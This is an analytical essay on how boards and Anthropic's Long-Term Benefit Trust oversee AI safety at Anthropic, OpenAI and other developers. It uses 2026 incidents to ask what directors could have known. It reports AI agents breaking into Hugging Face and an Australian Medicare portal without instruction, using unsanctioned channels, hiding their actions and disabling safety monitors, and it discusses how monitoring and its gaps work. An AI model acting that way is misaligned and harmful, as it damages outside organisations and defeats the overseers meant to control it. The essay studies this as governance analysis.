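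The main power of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes from a special class of share that lets them elect and remove directors. In the original design, they would choose one of five directors, then two, then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They also receive advance notice of certain important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's account based on the company's certificate of incorporation, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Both concern who controls the company and its models, so a trustee who received only those notices might not know that a model had failed a safety test.

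Commentators disagree about how strong the trust is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects. These accounts are largely compatible. The trust can block a plan that needs its approval under the exception in the Responsible Scaling Policy. For anything else, it would have to persuade or replace its directors, which would be slow if a release were ten days away.

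The possibility of removal could still affect how directors behave. If they expect the trustees to ask in six months why they approved something, they may examine it more carefully now. For this to work, the trustees need to find out what the directors saw, which again raises the problem of who tells them.

### A majority with conditions

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Before the planned listing, the trust elected four directors, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and other investors elected Yasmin Razavi. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority.

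The trust soon lost that majority and let months pass without making the one appointment that would have restored it. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and on 7 October loops reported that his seat was still empty. That left the trust's three remaining directors and three others. The company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he is a director without a conflict of interest, so he would have decided if the two groups had voted against each other on whether to delay a model. There is no evidence that any such vote took place, and directors don't always side with whoever elected them.

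If Anthropic goes public, a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold a special share, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share would carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder would have one vote on how to use the share, so any four could decide while all seven remain. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board.

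According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated rewrite of an Associated Press story, the trust now chooses three of its four directors outright but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth. Sharma also mentions extra approval requirements for one seat. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on a nominating committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. If the trust and the committee couldn't agree on the fourth director, the board might again be split three against three.

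Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly with its prospectus, four days after Bilanz complained on 22 October that nobody had disclosed the trust's terms. loops had also called for the company to publish them. Outside shareholders will still find the agreement hard to enforce. Sharma explains that an investor, or a group of them, must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and keep that much throughout the case. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, given in a Reuters article carried by KSL, a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion. Qualifying would cost somewhat less, because the shares of Anthropic's strategic partners carry no votes, but very few investors could do it. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement separately.

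Anthropic's 2 November update to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), kept both the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported on 13 November that the company still planned to list that month. So far, the listing seems to have changed how people become directors much more than what directors see.

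### Is the trust too weak?

Before the trust agreement became public, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops later found no such stockholder power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, and guessed that any mechanism for ending the trust must be in the then-unpublished agreement.

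Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the company's own managers and staff are best placed to defeat the trust, rather than the profit-seeking outside investors critics had feared. The trust would therefore protect better against pressure from investors than against a mistaken decision that everyone at the company supports. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that such an alliance is plausible, since most of its employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

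Mowshowitz also called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's known membership and powers support this view. The trustees can make sure that sensible, independent people sit on the board, but they don't have to be able to judge a safety test. Even if judging tests isn't the trust's job, the Responsible Scaling Policy sometimes calls for the trustees to approve a Risk Report, and their approval is a weak check if they can't assess the report.

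The founders' special share has defenders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven people, with the share sale of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk. The founders also have the specific knowledge of the work that Fama and Jensen valued in insiders. But several of them run the projects that the board is supposed to supervise, and as a group they elect some of the board's members.

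The experts ABC News quoted worried more about the mission itself. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed to Musk's purchase of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse a very high bid because they owed their shareholders the money. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have been able to weigh other things. Anthropic's directors could likewise defend a costly delay as part of their legal duty, but the same freedom makes it harder to prove them wrong if they decide that a quick release benefits humanity.

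### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Less information is available about the other large developers. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, which commits each company to designate an independent committee of directors. The accord doesn't name the committees or their members, and it doesn't require the companies to publish this information. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the accord whether a committee exists, what information it receives or whether it has ever objected to anything.

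Microsoft hasn't promised even that much. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft's board may still pay just as much attention to AI, because a board can oversee a risk without telling the White House.

An independent committee would face different obstacles at each company. Alphabet, which owns Google, also runs an enormous advertising business, so a director's 300 hours a year have to cover much more than model training. At xAI, now part of SpaceX, a committee would have to be willing to refuse Musk, who signed the accord for xAI and also runs SpaceX. Even if its members received and understood every test result, they might be unable to make him wait.

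### Powers on paper and powers in use

The table compares the bodies using company statements, the accord and press accounts. "None reported" means that no such right appears in these sources, though an internal charter or contract may grant one.

| Body | Members' technical background | Information it is entitled to | Direct access to staff | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Kolter heads a university machine-learning department; Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI | Briefings by management on safety tests for major releases, and regular reports before and after release | Regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
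| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | A drug-company chief executive and a former finance chief | None reported in detail | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's full board | Mixed; includes the chief executive and the president | Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | Two directors work at the company | Must approve those Risk Reports; can otherwise give management orders |
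| Long-Term Benefit Trust | AI safety is one of several fields it draws on; its chair comes from global health | The same Risk Reports, and advance notice of certain actions | None reported | Must approve the same Risk Reports; otherwise has to work through directors |
| Committees promised by Google, Meta and xAI | The accord requires none | Reports from control teams and from internal and external auditors | None promised | None promised, though they must make sure that the company fixes problems |

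On paper, OpenAI's committee has the best combination of expertise, information and power over releases. Anthropic's arrangement is better in one respect, because its rule for Risk Reports also requires a body outside the board to agree. Neither company has said that its directors have a right to open test records whenever they like, which would let them check what managers tell them.

Few uses of these powers are on record. The SSC reviewed o1, and OpenAI adopted the recommendations from the committee's 90-day review. The trust has elected directors. Sharma explains when the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report, but mentions no case in which either refused.

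A committee's power to delay a release can be useful even if the committee never uses it, because managers who know about it may fix problems before the committee meets. A good committee might therefore seldom delay a release, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that approves everything.

A few more years without a refusal wouldn't settle the matter either, just as a director can't judge a refinery's safety by ten years without an explosion. If managers propose an unsafe release one time in twenty, even a committee that stops every unsafe release has about a 60% chance of stopping none in ten proposals. Ten releases without a refusal would therefore be only weak evidence against the committee, and no evidence in its favour.

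The companies could publish more revealing figures, such as how many days before a release the directors got the test results, how often they asked for another test and whether they got it, and whether they talked to anyone management hadn't chosen. None of this would disclose how a model works. A committee that asked for more tests before four of the company's last ten releases would be easier to trust than one that had only reviewed all ten.

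Sharma suggests three further checks on whether a power to pause is real. The company should write down who can impose a pause and who can override it, and anyone who overrides it should record their reasons before the release. The board should ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Managers who bypass a safeguard should face consequences that the board set in advance. The first and third checks would help in the earlier example of a release due in ten days, because everyone would already know whether the chief executive was allowed to say no.

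Rough arithmetic is possible for the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, so its costs were about $17.6 billion. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion. That would cover costs at the same level for about seven quarters with no revenue at all, a far worse situation than a delay to one model would cause. Costs will rise, since the company has committed to $895.4 billion of computing, but it could almost certainly still afford to hold back one model for 90 days.

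Competition, rather than a shortage of cash, may make a pause hard. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models become able to improve their own successors. A director who accepts that claim will see a three-month delay as a threat to the company's survival, however much cash it has.

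## Could a board have known of the 2026 agent incidents?

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. It happened while the companies were training and testing them, so a committee could not have used its clearest power, delaying a release, to stop it. OpenAI has since published a timeline of what its staff noticed, which makes it possible to ask what its directors could have known and when.

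### Who noticed, and when

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking a test of hacking ability compromised parts of the platform between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff found evidence linking the agents to the attack.

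Staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July.

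The second incident happened on 18 June in America (19 June in Australia). An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending took non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching old test and training runs. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

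Much less is public about the other developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations, and Google's models did the same during a test in May. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, says these attacks happened without the companies' knowledge.

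| Event | When management found out | When the board or its committee heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents communicate and reach the internet without permission, May | A team saw it in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant it was | Not public | August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal breach, 18 June | By 12 August (security team) | Not public | Late September |
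| OpenAI: suspicious activity in a test, 27 June | The same day (on-call staff) | Not public | August |
| OpenAI: intrusion into an internal system, found 5 July | The same day (incident responders) | Not public | August, in detail |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 19 July (first alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | Exact date not public; the SSC was overseeing the review by 24 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
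| Anthropic: breaches during evaluations | By 30 July | Not public | 30 July |
| Google: breaches during a test in May | Some time after the breaches | Not public | By the autumn |

The only date in the board's column comes from a 24 July statement that the SSC was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident, quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has the same sentence on its disclosure page, which it published on 21 July but later updated. The directors may have heard sooner, but if staff had telephoned a director as soon as they made the connection on 20 July, that director would still have known only a day before the public.

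A board can fail to stop an incident like these for three different reasons:

- nobody at the company has noticed it;
- management, or someone who works for it, knows and the board doesn't;
- the board knows and doesn't act.

More contact with staff helps directors only when the staff know something the directors don't. If nobody has noticed the incident, even honest staff will tell a director that all is well. Talking to staff again also gives directors little they can use if they already know about the problem, as happened at Boeing between the two crashes.

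### When nobody has noticed

From 11 July until at least 19 July, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days. If a director had asked on 14 July whether any agent had attacked another company, the head of security would have sincerely said no. In Dye's model of disclosure, managers can withhold bad news because outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who have none, but here the managers had none to withhold.

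The director could still have learned that the company might not notice an attack. Months before the incidents, according to DT Next, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. The employees' worry looks well founded. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the July evaluations.

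A director who had met either employee, or had asked for a list of everything that ran without monitors, could have known about this weakness before any agent exploited it. She wouldn't have needed inside information to ask, because in May METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to hide what they had done.

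Finding the incidents takes more monitoring than people can do by hand. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were using an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Suppose a person needs five minutes to check what one agent did in an hour. Checking 1,200 agents would then take 100 people on duty day and night, or about 420 employees working 40-hour weeks. If software reads everything first and passes on only the most suspicious 1%, one person on duty can read the remaining twelve cases an hour.

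That ratio gets worse as the number of agents grows. OpenAI's search through its old records covered billions of runs, and a monitor that raised a false alarm on one run in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms per billion runs. The software therefore has to rank its alarms by severity and, for the most severe, be able to stop the agents before a person has finished reading the alarm.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, the whole process takes about an hour, which is faster than any board can act or should try to.

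OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved those monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they may not work as well on a different one. Agents can also switch monitors off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases in October in which agents disabled or weakened monitors during internal jobs.

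A director's job here is to find out whether the monitoring works. She could ask what share of training and testing it covers, how long it was off during the quarter, and how many planted incidents it caught. OpenAI is already adding automated checks of this kind to its security systems. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a monitor that misses 6% of incidents still has about a 5% chance of catching 50 planted incidents out of 50 (0.94^50).

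### Warnings that stopped on the way up

The late-May sighting is different because people at OpenAI did know something, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the agents' communications or why they mattered. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter statement of the same day says they "should have".

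A director who talked to a few research teams around each board meeting would have had a fair chance of hearing about the late-May sighting before the attack, provided she picked the right team and someone thought the sighting worth mentioning. If a board meets seven times a year at even intervals, its meetings are 52 days apart. The chance that a meeting falls in the 46 days between the sighting and the attack is then about 88%. For the 14 days between the 27 June alert and the attack, it is about 27%.

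She might not have understood what it meant, since OpenAI's own specialists didn't at first. But she could have asked the team whether they had told the people in charge of security. That question takes no knowledge of machine learning, and an honest answer might have connected what two parts of the company knew separately.

The June alert is harder to use as an argument for operational contact. The staff on duty had investigated the activity and decided to let the test continue. A director who called them that evening would have heard their professional judgment, which turned out to be wrong, and would have had little basis for overruling it. Knowing how many alerts that month were false alarms would also help in assessing this case.

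Which manager the board listens to also matters. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executives once the response was under way. But employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, a board that relied on its chief executive for news about security would have received it second-hand.

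OpenAI is writing a protocol for agents that misbehave. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop work, and who may approve restarting it. None of the four parts OpenAI describes requires anyone to tell the SSC. OpenAI could easily add such a requirement, but it should not cover every incident. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is more than one organisation a day since 20 July, and directors who received a separate warning about each would probably stop reading them. They could instead be told within a day about any agent that entered an outside system, and get a monthly list of the other incidents.

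### The Medicare delay

Among these incidents, OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach comes closest to a case where a board may have known and not acted. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later. The SSC was already overseeing the review of the Hugging Face attack, and the search that followed that attack uncovered the Medicare breach. No public information shows whether the directors heard about the breach or, if they did, whether they accepted the delay or objected without success.

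Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

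Kwon also said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and that this had not been enough, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish account of The Guardian's reporting. A break-in at a foreign government's website is also a legal and diplomatic problem, which a board would normally expect to hear about. But managers send technical matters to technical staff, so treating the breach as one may have determined who was told before anyone asked whether the directors should be.

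If the SSC did know during those 29 days, a deadline would have shortened them, but closer contact with the security team would not have. For example, a rule could give OpenAI three days to notify any organisation its agents have entered. Directors could then check a list of dates to see whether management had complied.

The Australian government had trouble passing the news upward too. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Documents that a minister tabled in November show that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Nobody in the government seems to have been hiding anything.

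### Who decided to stop?

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times after the attack, and those decisions might show the SSC in action.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. In August it paused some development of its next model, Astra (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI describes these as its own decisions.

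The SSC's documented role is smaller. OpenAI says the SSC oversaw the review and that the repairs went through the company's usual safety governance, in which an internal group of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The SSC may have pressed for a pause, approved one or only heard about it afterwards.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September was a better test, because the SSC can delay releases. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the critical threshold for cyber capability. This seems a likely occasion for a director to ask for another month of testing. The committee may have done so, or may have had good reasons to be satisfied, but its deliberations are not public. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm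 not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Paul Christiano joined the SSC only that month, so he was barely in a position to help.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to the company. On this evidence, management itself decided to hold back the model.

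Shelving the release over a test result counts somewhat in management's favour, because it gives the board more reason to trust what managers say about the next one. But managers can act only on results they have, so the decision is no reassurance about incidents like the Medicare breach. It also shouldn't count as a success for the SSC unless the committee turns out to have had a part in it. There is no public record of what Anthropic's safety and risk committee did about the breaches the company disclosed in July.

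### One safety team or several?

OpenAI may also have changed who prepares the risk information its directors see. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

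*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts of whether OpenAI disbanded the team. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Both sides accept that description but disagree about whether the change amounts to disbanding the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin concludes that no single team now has a view of all the risks.

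BP's directors lost sight of individual refineries because managers combined the refineries' figures. Dividing safety by subject could cause the opposite problem, in which directors see each risk but not the total. Suppose a board would accept no more than a 5% yearly chance of a serious accident, and three specialists each report a 2% chance in their own subject. Each figure is under the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³).

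Some incidents also don't fall under a single subject. OpenAI says in its report that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories and may need experts from several teams. In May, one group saw the agents' behaviour and another later handled the security response. Dividing the work by subject could create more boundaries like the one between those groups.

One reasonable argument for the change is that specialists who sit with the teams doing the work may notice more than a central group would. The Safety Advisory Group also still assesses models across subjects, and Jain can combine the reports herself. If she does, the board would depend heavily on her summary, so the SSC should also hear from the subject leads directly and ask someone for the total across subjects.

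### What the investigators looked at

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, but mostly to learn why the agents behaved as they did. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

The review left out some of the most useful days for establishing who told whom. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the late-May sighting and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI is reviewing its own handling of the early warnings.

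METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would include checking which safeguards were active. An inquiry into how the incidents were reported would need other evidence, such as emails, meeting notes and interviews with managers. WilmerHale had that kind of access when it examined Altman's dismissal, so there is a precedent at the same company.

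Staff would also have to be willing to talk. Two of the three employees OpenAI fired in the autumn had worked on its Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the incident. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

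The SSC could fill in part of the table without waiting for an investigation. It knows when it first heard about the late-May sighting, the June alert and the Medicare breach, and publishing those three dates would reveal nothing about how to attack anyone.
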